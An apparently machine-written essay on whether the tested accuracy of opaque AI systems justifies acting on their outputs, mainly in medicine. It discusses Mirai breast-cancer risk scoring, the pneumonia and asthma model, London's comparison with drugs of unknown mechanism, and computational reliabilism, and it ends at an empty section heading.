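# Whether accuracy and reliability can justify acting on AI outputs that nobody can explain

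## Opaque systems, accuracy and the question at issue

Many AI systems used in medicine, lending, policing and science turn data about a case into a score, label or recommendation in a way that nobody, including their builders, can follow. Some of these systems are right very often, and people disagree about whether that is enough to justify acting on their outputs. One side holds that thorough testing is enough, as trials are for a drug whose mechanism is unknown. The other holds that anyone who acts on an output must be able to give reasons for it, and that a good record is not the right kind of reason.

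One ordinary case is breast cancer screening at a city hospital in the United States that serves many uninsured patients. Before a radiologist looks at a woman's routine mammogram, a program called Mirai uses it to compute her risk of breast cancer within the next year. If her score falls in the top tenth, a research coordinator offers her an immediate reading, but nobody can tell her what the program found, because its output is a number. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,145 such mammograms. Mirai flagged 525 women, including 17 of the 25 in whom screening found cancer. Flagged women who accepted the offer got their results in a median of 13 minutes, compared with more than three hours for flagged women on ordinary days. Those who needed further imaging typically completed it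 in little over an hour instead of 35 days.

### How a learned model comes to be opaque

Mirai is free, open-source software, so its opacity does not come from secrecy. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses "shallow opacity" for cases where an institution could find out why its system refused someone a credit card but does not tell them. The institution could remove that opacity by disclosing the reason. Mirai is opaque even to experts because of how such programs are developed.

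Mirai is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple threshold-like function. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), designers choose the network's layout but leave the weights to a training procedure. The procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The developers then test the network on examples they had held back, and usually put it to use if it does well.

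Nobody at any stage writes down a rule such as "a dense patch of this shape raises the risk". Anyone can read the weights, but reading them does not reveal which patterns in the world they encode. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, which is the failure to understand how training arrived at those weights. They argue that full access to the training process does not remove learning opacity, because the outcome is highly sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and each adjustment affects the next. Since these features are part of learning itself, some of the opacity may be irreducible.

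The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation and predates current AI systems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The process is essentially opaque when X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. For example, humans are too slow to follow a computation of billions of steps. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on the person and on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys draws a comparison with a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. Müller prefers a later version by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, on which a process is opaque to a person who cannot survey the steps that would justify its result.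 In that sense, a system is opaque, or a black box, if no person can follow its steps from input to output in a way that shows why the output is right.

Learned networks are harder to follow than the simulations Humphreys had in mind. Durán (2025) recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that Humphreys had earlier traced opacity to speed, so that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. But nobody wrote Mirai's rule the way scientists wrote the equations behind those simulations, so a person could watch every multiplication and still not know what in the breast tissue had mattered. Humphreys came to see this, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up his later idea of representational opacity, which holds that a network's internal features need not correspond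 to any familiar concept.

### Interpretable models, explanations and reasons

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. Some want an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation, such as a score that adds points for age, family history and past biopsies. Others would keep the opaque system and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards by approximating the system. A heat map laid over a scan is a common form. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) warns that a substitute model works differently inside from the original and can therefore be a highly unreliable guide to it.

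A simpler model can predict almost as well as Mirai without fully explaining Mirai's scores. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) suspected that those scores depend on differences between the left and right breast. They built a second model around these differences, still partly a neural network, and ran it on 210,067 mammograms. Given one woman who developed cancer within a year and one who did not, it ranked the first higher 79% of the time, compared with 84% for Mirai. However, the two models' scores correlated at about 0.68, which leaves more than half of the variation in Mirai's scores unaccounted for. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that asymmetry is a key to how Mirai works, which may well be true, but asymmetry evidently does not explain all of what Mirai does.

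Neither kind of tool supplies a justifying reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of a decision. Müller observes that someone who asks why a bank turned them down wants reasons as well as causes. Suppose the bank's model simply adds up scores, and an applicant can see that she was refused because of her postcode. She has a complete explanation of the output but still no reason to think the refusal was right. A decision can also be justified without an explanation of the output. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey passage which holds that a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. A radiologist who looks at a flagged mammogram and sees a suspicious mass has a reason to order a biopsy, whatever caused the system to flag the image.

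Chatbots give fluent reasons on request, which makes it easy to mistake a justification of an answer for an account of how it was produced. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a chatbot generates these reasons in the same way as the original answer, and that they justify the answer at the level of content but do not trace the computation behind it. The reasons may be good even if they played no part in producing the answer.

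### What it means for a system to be right

Claims that a system is "95% accurate" can mislead badly when the condition it screens for is rare. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a disease. It flags 90% of those who have it and clears 95% of those who do not.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
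| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the system flags, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 9,405 of 9,900. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) stress in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that both figures are conditional on whether a person is ill, which nobody knows at the time. A doctor and patient interpreting a result need the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of it, here 99.9%.

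Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If 10% of the 10,000 were ill, two in three flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A system can therefore look impressive in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, but raise mostly false alarms in general screening.

Accuracy is how often outputs match the label taken as correct on a given set of cases. In the example, it is 9,495 of 10,000, or 94.95%. A rule that called everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but would identify no one who was ill. Similarly, by Chung and colleagues' counts, Mirai's flags agreed with the outcome of screening for about 88% of the women, while saying that none had cancer would have agreed for 99.4%. Van Calster and colleagues advise against judging medical models by accuracy, partly because accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

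A system that outputs probabilities is well calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 15% risk, about 15 in 100 turn out to have the disease. The system in the example would be well calibrated if it printed "15%" beside each flag. Printing "90%" instead would leave its sensitivity and specificity unchanged but give every flagged patient a false impression of their risk. Van Calster and colleagues found poor calibration in ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, when they examined it on 894 women. It was good at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones, but the women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

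All these figures describe cases for which somebody already knows the answer. Reliability is the tendency to give correct outputs across all the cases in which people will use the system, so they have to infer it from test results. External validation, which means testing on cases from another place or time, makes that inference safer.

### Believing, acting and answering

Arguments about opaque systems often conflate three questions: whether a person may believe an output, whether they may act on it, and whether they can answer for having acted.

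In the example above, a doctor may believe that a flagged patient's risk has risen from 1% to about 15%, if the testing was sound. The doctor should not believe that the patient is ill, since the patient probably is not. Computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable system justifies belief in its outputs whether or not anyone can explain them, concerns beliefs such as this estimate of risk. Its defenders do not extend it to action. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a physician may be justified in trusting a result without yet being justified in acting on it.

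Whether to act on an output depends partly on the harm a false alarm would do. The example yields five or six false alarms for each case found, which does little harm if the next step is a second look at an image but a lot if it is major surgery. For ADNEX, where the choice is between a conservative and a more extensive operation, Van Calster and colleagues cite a common recommendation to choose the extensive one once the chance of malignancy reaches 10%. That means accepting nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from different countries proposed cut-offs from 5% to 40%. A patient with a 15% risk would get the extensive operation under the 5% cut-off but not under the 40% one, even though the system is the same. Mirai's flags produced about 30 false alarms per cancer found, which was tolerable because a flag led only to a faster reading.

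Even people who share a principle may disagree about how to act on a prediction. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Given the same prediction and the same concern for safety, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

The line between belief and action is not always so clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept that a clinician can be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But they add that a diagnostic system may have built-in assumptions about what counts as a normal body, and that a system recommending chemotherapy may rest on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the system is opaque,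 doctor and patient can do little to find such judgements. This seems right, and it means that a doctor who thinks she is only accepting a finding may also be accepting somebody's values.

Suppose the baby is given antibiotics and suffers from them, and the parents ask the physician why she prescribed them. She can point to the flag and to the system's record, but critics of reliabilism deny that this is an answer. The parents have to ask her, since nobody can hold a program accountable. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts relying on a bridge, which requires only that the bridge keep holding, with trusting a colleague, who has made a commitment and can answer for breaking it. A physician might judge the risk correctly and choose a sensible treatment, yet still have little to tell the parents.

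### Outputs that people can check

Opacity matters much less when people can check an output directly, because they can then accept it without knowing how the system produced it. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of how many arithmetic operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in a standard theoretical model. It came with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a blogger rebuilt that version within a day. The build took about four hours and turned up no unfinished steps or added assumptions, and a deliberately altered theorem failed the check, as it should.

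Such a check still depends on a reliable checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. But people found and patched the bug, and anyone can recheck an old proof on the repaired version.

Some medical outputs are easier to verify than others. A biopsy can show within weeks whether a flagged woman has a tumour now. Her risk for the coming year cannot be verified this way, because she has to decide before the year is over, and a single outcome neither confirms nor refutes a figure of 15%. Treatment can also destroy the evidence. Véliz and colleagues note that overtreatment is hard to recognise when surgeons remove a tumour that would never have threatened the patient. The dispute is about outputs that nobody can verify when the decision is due. In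 the sepsis case the physicians could wait to see whether symptoms appear, but by then some babies would have an infection that early antibiotics might have prevented.

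## The argument from drugs whose mechanism is unknown

When nobody can verify an output before a decision is due, a doctor can rely on little except the system's past performance. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing how, and London holds that they may use opaque systems on similar terms. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found that London had become the figurehead of those who think it need not be. The publications were divided, and opinion had not shifted towards either side in six years of debate.

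### Why medicine differs from bridge-building

London starts from the opposing view, which the computer scientist William Swartout expressed in 1983. A physician who consults a human expert may ask whether the expert considered some factor, or how much a finding affected the conclusion, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Swartout wanted consulting programs to meet the same standard, which requires a causal model of the field and principles for acting on that knowledge.

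Structural engineers can explain their decisions. They know which properties of a site and a material matter, can calculate within a useful margin how a bridge will behave under load, and can tell a client which features are negotiable and why. London agrees that such explanations are valuable, because they let outsiders judge an expert's decisions and protect outsiders from arbitrary ones. But engineers can give these explanations only because they know the relevant causes almost completely, and doctors usually do not.

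For fields where knowledge is less complete, London turns to Aristotle, who compares two people giving advice about diet. One knows from experience that chicken is good for health but doesn't know why. The other knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. A complete science of medicine would combine both kinds of knowledge. If only one is available, Aristotle prefers experience, since people act on particular facts. He also warns against demanding an explanation in every field, because in some it is enough to establish that something is so.

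Modern doctors, like the person who recommends chicken, often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers still cannot explain why it works. McCoy and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, give acetaminophen, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples.

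London next argues that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because participants who took the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use. London infers that a carefully tested result is often more secure than the theory meant to explain it.

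If that is right, an opaque system should be judged mainly by how well it performs compared with the alternatives. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because its staff can follow the calculation will miss more disease or order more needless tests. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit to patients offsets these risks.

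The historical examples don't fully support this conclusion. Radical mastectomy shows what can happen when an explanation replaces a trial, but people who ask for interpretable models generally want them tested as well. The charge of lethal prejudice therefore applies only where a hospital has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. London's wording allows for this, since a simpler model that performed equally well would be no worse for patients.

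### The conditions London attaches

London thinks that justifying the use of a system takes more than a high score on past cases. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been validated for, much as a drug's approval specifies what the drug is for. Developers would test the system on several datasets that reflect the variety of places where people will use it, and would look for the circumstances in which its performance breaks down.

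Before hospitals adopted the system, researchers would compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients from enrollment onward. The trial would measure clinically important outcomes rather than agreement with labels. After adoption, hospitals would keep auditing the system and reassess its accuracy as their patients and practices changed.

These conditions are demanding, and meeting them takes more than accuracy. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, criticises London's view but commends its emphasis on clinical outcomes, because more accurate diagnosis does not always make patients healthier. A system might, for instance, find more tumours that would never have caused harm.

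The conditions also limit what a validated system may be used to decide. Most learned models pick up associations, and London warns that these don't show what would happen if somebody intervened. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance that a patient would be readmitted. That association may help to predict readmissions without showing how to prevent them.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

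The standard example of what can go wrong with an accurate but opaque system comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate model was a neural network. On one set of data, it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The team still decided that the network was too dangerous to use.

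The reason was a rule that a different program had learned from the same data. This program was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but on reflection they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital used the network to decide whom to treat at home, it might send asthmatics home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

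The team could have fixed how the network handled asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had therefore classed them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

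Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found evidence that this worry was justified. They fitted a generalised additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. This kind of model adds up the contributions of separate factors, with a curve for each showing how its values raise or lower the risk, and their version also included some pairs of factors. The asthma pattern appeared again, and so did two patterns the earlier project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana believes the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern, in which case repairing it for asthma alone would have left other patients in danger.

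Critics take the case to show that good test results can hide a dangerous flaw that only a readable model reveals. More test cases of the same kind would not have exposed the flaw. The patients in the test data had received the same sort of care as those in the training data, so a prediction that an asthmatic would survive was usually correct.

London draws a different lesson. The network was predicting who would die given standard medical care, and for that purpose its low score for asthmatics was "actuarially correct". Doctors could even have used it to find patients who were dying despite standard care and might need something more. It was wrong only when used to predict who would die if sent home, a use nobody had validated. Caruana concedes much of this. An insurer setting money aside for future claims would want a model that includes the asthma pattern, while a hospital deciding on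 admissions would not, so whether the model is correct depends on its use.

London also claims that, with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is very dangerous without intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) likewise predicts that a model retrained with information about care would show asthma raising the risk. But *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) cautions that adding this information as another input may not be enough, because treatment can be part of how a condition affects the outcome. Also, a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know what would happen without intensive care, and the records contain few such cases if nearly all asthmatics received it.

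Reading the model does not give the answer either. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes editing a pneumonia model by hand to give asthmatics an average risk, and calls the change conservative because their true risk may be higher. Readers of the model could see that its original figure was wrong for deciding admissions, but they could not get the right figure from it. This supports London's warning that people who can read an association may mistake it for a cause.

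London's diagnosis of the error seems correct, and his conditions would have kept the network out of admissions decisions until somebody had tested it on them. His critics better explain how the error came to light. Anyone could have asked in advance how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, but by Caruana's account the doctors worked out what had happened only after they saw the rule. A prospective trial would have revealed the problem only if asthmatics had died at home, and it might have missed the problem altogether. Suppose a trial put 10,000 pneumonia patients in each group, including 500 with asthma, and produced the following results (the figures are invented).

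| | Deaths under usual care | Deaths when the network guides admission |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients with asthma | 25 | 75 |
| 9,500 other patients | 1,045 | 855 |
| All 10,000 patients | 1,070 | 930 |

The trial would count as a success, with 140 fewer deaths, even though three times as many asthmatics had died. Researchers would notice this if they compared the asthmatics separately, but they would first have to think of checking asthma, and then chest pain and anything else that might matter. With a readable model, they can see which groups might be worth comparing.

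### The treatment and the choice of treatment

A more basic problem with the comparison to lithium is that an AI system may be making the recommendation, which is the doctor's role when a drug is prescribed. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can fully explain the choice, even though how the drug then acts on the patient's brain is a mystery. If an opaque system recommends the lithium, the choice is unexplained too. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, object for this reason that a system capable of making decisions is unlike the drugs and devices that clinical trials usually assess.

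A defender of London can reply that researchers can treat the use of a system as the intervention. They can randomly assign some patients to doctors who consult the system and others to doctors who do not. If the first group does better, doctors have evidence for consulting the system, just as they have evidence for prescribing lithium. This removes much of the difficulty, since the intervention in a trial need not be a chemical.

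However, a drug trial usually tests one treatment for one condition, while a trial of an AI system tests many recommendations at once. The system trial's result is an average over all of them, as in the invented pneumonia figures, and it may be favourable even if some recommendations are consistently bad. Larger trials with more comparisons between groups would help, but no trial could examine every combination of symptoms a system might respond to.

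Drugs have a version of the same problem, because a treatment that helps on average may harm some patients. Stier (2026) argues in *Lost in digitalization* that a system's success with a population is not evidence that it will succeed with a particular patient who has never followed its advice before, but overlooks that the same is true of lithium and a patient who has never taken it. Grote also worries about how well a system's overall performance carries over to single cases, but acknowledges the parallel with drugs. The two cases do differ in the opportunity to correct a mistake. A psychiatrist can watch how a patient responds to lithium over several weeks and adjust the dose or stop, but a recommendation to remove an organ allows no such adjustment.

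The people using a system also affect the result. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, point out that people respond differently to an algorithm's outputs than to their own judgements or a colleague's advice. A trial therefore measures the combined effect of a system and the particular staff using it. Drug trials are somewhat similar, since a pill works only if patients take it, but an experienced team that ignores a system's worst suggestions may get much better results than a new team that follows all of them. Researchers can partly address this by running the trial in the kind of hospital that will use the system.

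### Matching labels and causing recovery

A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery. Because chance decides who receives the drug, the two groups tend to be alike in age, severity of illness and everything else that might affect the outcome, including factors nobody has thought of. If the groups then fare differently, the drug is the likely reason. A classifier's accuracy on past cases does not show what would happen to patients if doctors acted on its outputs. Someone who cites lithium to defend a system tested only on past cases is comparing a drug that has passed randomised trials with a system that has not yet been through one.

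London's conditions meet this objection directly, because they include a prospective trial against standard care. If the trial assigns patients at random, it can provide the same kind of causal evidence for using a system that drug trials provide for a drug. The individual scores would still be predictions, however. A trial might show that patients do better when doctors consult a risk score, without showing that a patient with a low score would be safe at home.

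Some decisions require only a prediction. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz defend using purely predictive models to guide public policy, provided that certain conditions hold. Comparing Mirai, the breast cancer program, with the pneumonia network suggests one possible condition, which is that the action under consideration has not helped to produce the outcomes in the data. A hospital that offers faster readings to some women needs to know which of them are likely to have cancer, but not what caused the cancer or what treatment would do. The pneumonia network's predictions were a poor guide to whether the hospital should provide care, because they already reflected the effects of that care.

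The comparison with drugs also depends on whether a result obtained in one place will hold in another. Grote argues that doctors can often apply the result of a drug trial in ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, whereas distribution shift can undermine an AI system even at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this depends on the quality of the algorithm and its data, which open development practices would reveal, and that an explanation does not guarantee that a system will work elsewhere. Both points are right, but neither shows that AI systems are like drugs in this respect. A trial across many hospitals would narrow the difference, but a new hospital would still have good reason to run its own check of the system, which it would not normally do for lithium.

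### What partial knowledge of a mechanism adds

People expect lithium to work in the next town because they assume bodies there work much the same way. That assumption is itself a belief about mechanism, though a very general one. The dispute over whether medicine can do without such beliefs is older than the one about AI.

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences base causal claims on evidence of mechanisms as well as on statistical evidence. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives a precise version. To establish that A causes B in medicine, one normally has to establish two things:

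- A and B are correlated even after one takes account of potential confounders, meaning other variables that are correlated with both and might explain the link between them.
- Some mechanism exists that explains cases of B in terms of A and can account for the correlation.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer applied something like this standard to mobile phones. A large study had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a second large study confirmed it. Because the evidence for a mechanism was weak, the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation. It concluded that phones might cause cancer but that this was not established.

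Williamson's thesis conflicts with some versions of evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks kinds of evidence by how much doctors should rely on them. One ranking used in teaching puts animal and laboratory research below expert opinion, and the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms on its lowest level. Grote observes that London's argument fits well with such rankings. We might therefore expect anyone who accepts Williamson's thesis to reject London's argument.

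The thesis is compatible with what London says about lithium. Williamson stresses that it requires showing only that a mechanism exists, not how it works. Clinical studies alone can sometimes show this. According to Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde's *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (2018), that takes several large, well-designed, independent studies that consistently find an effect big enough to rule out other explanations, and such evidence is rare. A drug with an unknown mechanism can therefore meet the requirement, and so in principle could an opaque system, although a single trial would seldom be enough.

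Knowing some details of a mechanism also helps doctors foresee exceptions. Parkkinen and colleagues give the example of abacavir, an HIV drug licensed in the United States in 1998. About 5% of patients had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction to it, and doctors could not tell from reports of these reactions who was at risk. Researchers then noticed that similar reactions to other drugs involved certain molecules of the immune system, which led them to discover that the reaction to abacavir occurred only in people with the gene variant HLA-B*5701. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much less common. A larger trial would have measured the rate of reactions more precisely without suggesting which gene to examine.

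Partial knowledge of how a system works can be useful in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues' evidence that Mirai relies heavily on differences between the two breasts gives a hospital a reason to check its performance on women who have had surgery on one breast, a group that might otherwise not have been examined separately. Yoon and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was only detecting snow in the background of the photographs, so it would fail on photographs taken without snow.

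Critics of mechanistic reasoning can point to cases where it led doctors to harm patients. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because it seemed obvious that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Doctors also gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeat, believing that a steadier rhythm would prevent sudden death, until a trial showed that the drugs increased mortality. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that in many such cases nobody had examined the evidence for the supposed mechanism, and there was little more than a compelling story. They also accept that mechanistic studies do not normally justify a treatment without other evidence.

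London's example of radical mastectomy is likewise a good reason to distrust untested explanations, but a weak one for ignoring evidence about mechanisms once a trial is under way. This matters more for software than for drugs, because software is much easier to examine. Nobody knows how lithium works despite decades of research on the brain, whereas a developer can run a program thousands of times with small changes to the input and watch the output. Yoon and colleagues argue that finding errors in this way lets developers improve a model far more quickly and cheaply than a drug company can improve a drug. London could accept all this as a supplement to trials. He would object only if hospitals refused to use a successful system because the search for its mechanism had failed. The abacavir case supports him on that point, because doctors were prescribing the drug before anyone could explain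 the reaction.

### Software that changes after the trial

A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, but a developer can change a program at any time. Stier considers this the decisive reason to reject London's comparison. He distinguishes locked systems, which do not change once they are in use, from adaptive systems, which continue to learn from new data. An adaptive system's track record comes from earlier versions of it, and Stier expects future decision-support systems to be adaptive. He thinks even a locked system may be unpredictable if it searches various databases and so receives different kinds of data from day to day.

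Developers often lock opaque medical models before putting them on the market, as *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* points out, and a locked model always gives the same output for the same input. A regulator could require developers to lock every system and test each new version before release, much as a drug company has to show that a new formulation works. The objection is therefore to how developers manage software updates, and it also applies to interpretable models that they keep updating.

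Drugs are also less constant in their effects than Stier suggests. An antibiotic may stop working because the bacteria have evolved, even though its own chemistry has not changed. Doctors deal with this by monitoring resistance, which is comparable to the continued auditing that London asks for. Auditing is harder for a system that learns continuously, since it may have changed again by the time an audit is finished. A trial cannot establish the reliability of versions that do not yet exist, so a hospital that wants to rely on trial evidence has to give up continuous learning or limit how far the system can change between tests.

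### Reasons for prescribing lithium

The remaining difference is what a doctor can tell a patient. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who prescribe lithium understand their decision even though they do not understand the drug. They know that the patient has unstable moods and that lithium has helped with these in trials. They can look up how often it worked and what sort of people took part, and consider whether the patient is like them. A doctor who passes on an opaque system's recommendation may know the system's estimate of the chance of success, but not which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

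Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a system's training data just as easily as with the participants in a drug trial. This answers part of Chan's objection, because the comparison helps a doctor judge whether the system's record is relevant to the patient. But Chan anticipated the suggestion, and points out that a doctor who knows the ages and ethnic backgrounds in the data still does not know whether the model gave them any weight. The lithium prescription also rests on a connection between the patient's complaint and the treatment, which a comparison of populations does not provide.

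Doctors can often supply that connection themselves. If a system suggests lithium for a patient whose unstable moods the doctor had overlooked, the doctor can consult the trials and prescribe it for the usual reasons. Chan calls this using the system as a "co-pilot" and compares it to a spellchecker, which points out a mistake that the writer can then see. He has no objection to this use, and would also allow opaque recommendations for patients whose condition is so desperate that they have little to lose, if they give informed consent.

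His objection applies to the cases in between, where the doctor cannot confirm the recommendation independently. He argues that AI is also most promising in these cases, because a system might combine scattered evidence from many sources and propose a treatment that no doctor would have considered. Suppose it recommends a drug whose only published trials concern a different illness from the patient's. The doctor can look up the side effects and explain them to the patient. If researchers have run the kind of trial London wants, the doctor can add that patients whose doctors followed the system did better on the whole. A better trial would make that statement more credible, but the doctor still could not say what about this patient made the drug a sensible choice.

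## Computational reliabilism: justification from outside the algorithm

If justification doesn't require being able to give reasons, a doctor who cannot say why a drug suits a patient may still be justified in believing that it will probably help. The best-known theory without this requirement is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's examples, quoted in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998), perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to the truth, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error. On this theory, someone who recognises a friend's face is justified in believing who it is, even if she cannot describe how she recognised it. Part of the theory's appeal,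 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), is that it explains justification through reliability, which we can understand without relying on notions such as good evidence.

Durán and Formanek applied this theory to computer simulations in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended the idea to medicine with an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who cannot follow its calculations are justified in trusting that a dose is right, because the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma took over four signs of reliability from the 2018 paper:

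- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is only a by-product of some simplification in the model
- a history of successful and failed implementations
- expert knowledge

### Two definitions of a justified output

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning in general and defines it alongside the view he opposes.

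- **Justification by transparency:** a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
- **Justification by reliability:** a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithmic system. Such a system gives outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with a range of reliability indicators.

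Few defenders of transparency would accept the first definition. The applicant whose bank refused her because of her postcode knows the path to the output but still has no reason to think the refusal was right. People who ask for interpretable models want to see the path to judge whether it is a good one. Durán and Jongsma also argue that a program built to display the workings of an opaque system is usually opaque itself, so users have no better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the original system. That is a fair objection to many post hoc explanations, but not to a score that a doctor can add up by hand.

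Durán calls his own view externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm. In Goldman's theory, a belief can also be justified by something the believer doesn't know. A nurse who had never heard how dose-AI was tested would be justified in believing its outputs, as long as it was in fact reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that Durán and Formanek also want users to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. This requirement makes the theory more useful to a hospital, which has to choose between systems without knowing for certain which are reliable. But it also means that users still have to produce evidence about the system, even though they don't have to explain its output.

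Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, not as the share of outputs that have been true so far. He follows the philosopher William Alston and offers little argument, because he thinks the distinction doesn't matter for his purposes. It can matter a lot to people who use a system, since a past success rate depends on which cases happened to come up. Durán's 2025 paper describes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, whose navigation software contained parts reused from Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that one part of the software could store, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. By its record, the software had been reliable until then, but it had never had a propensity to work on Ariane 5 flights. The drawback of Durán's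 definition is that nobody can observe a propensity directly, so people have to infer it from indicators.

### Three types of indicator

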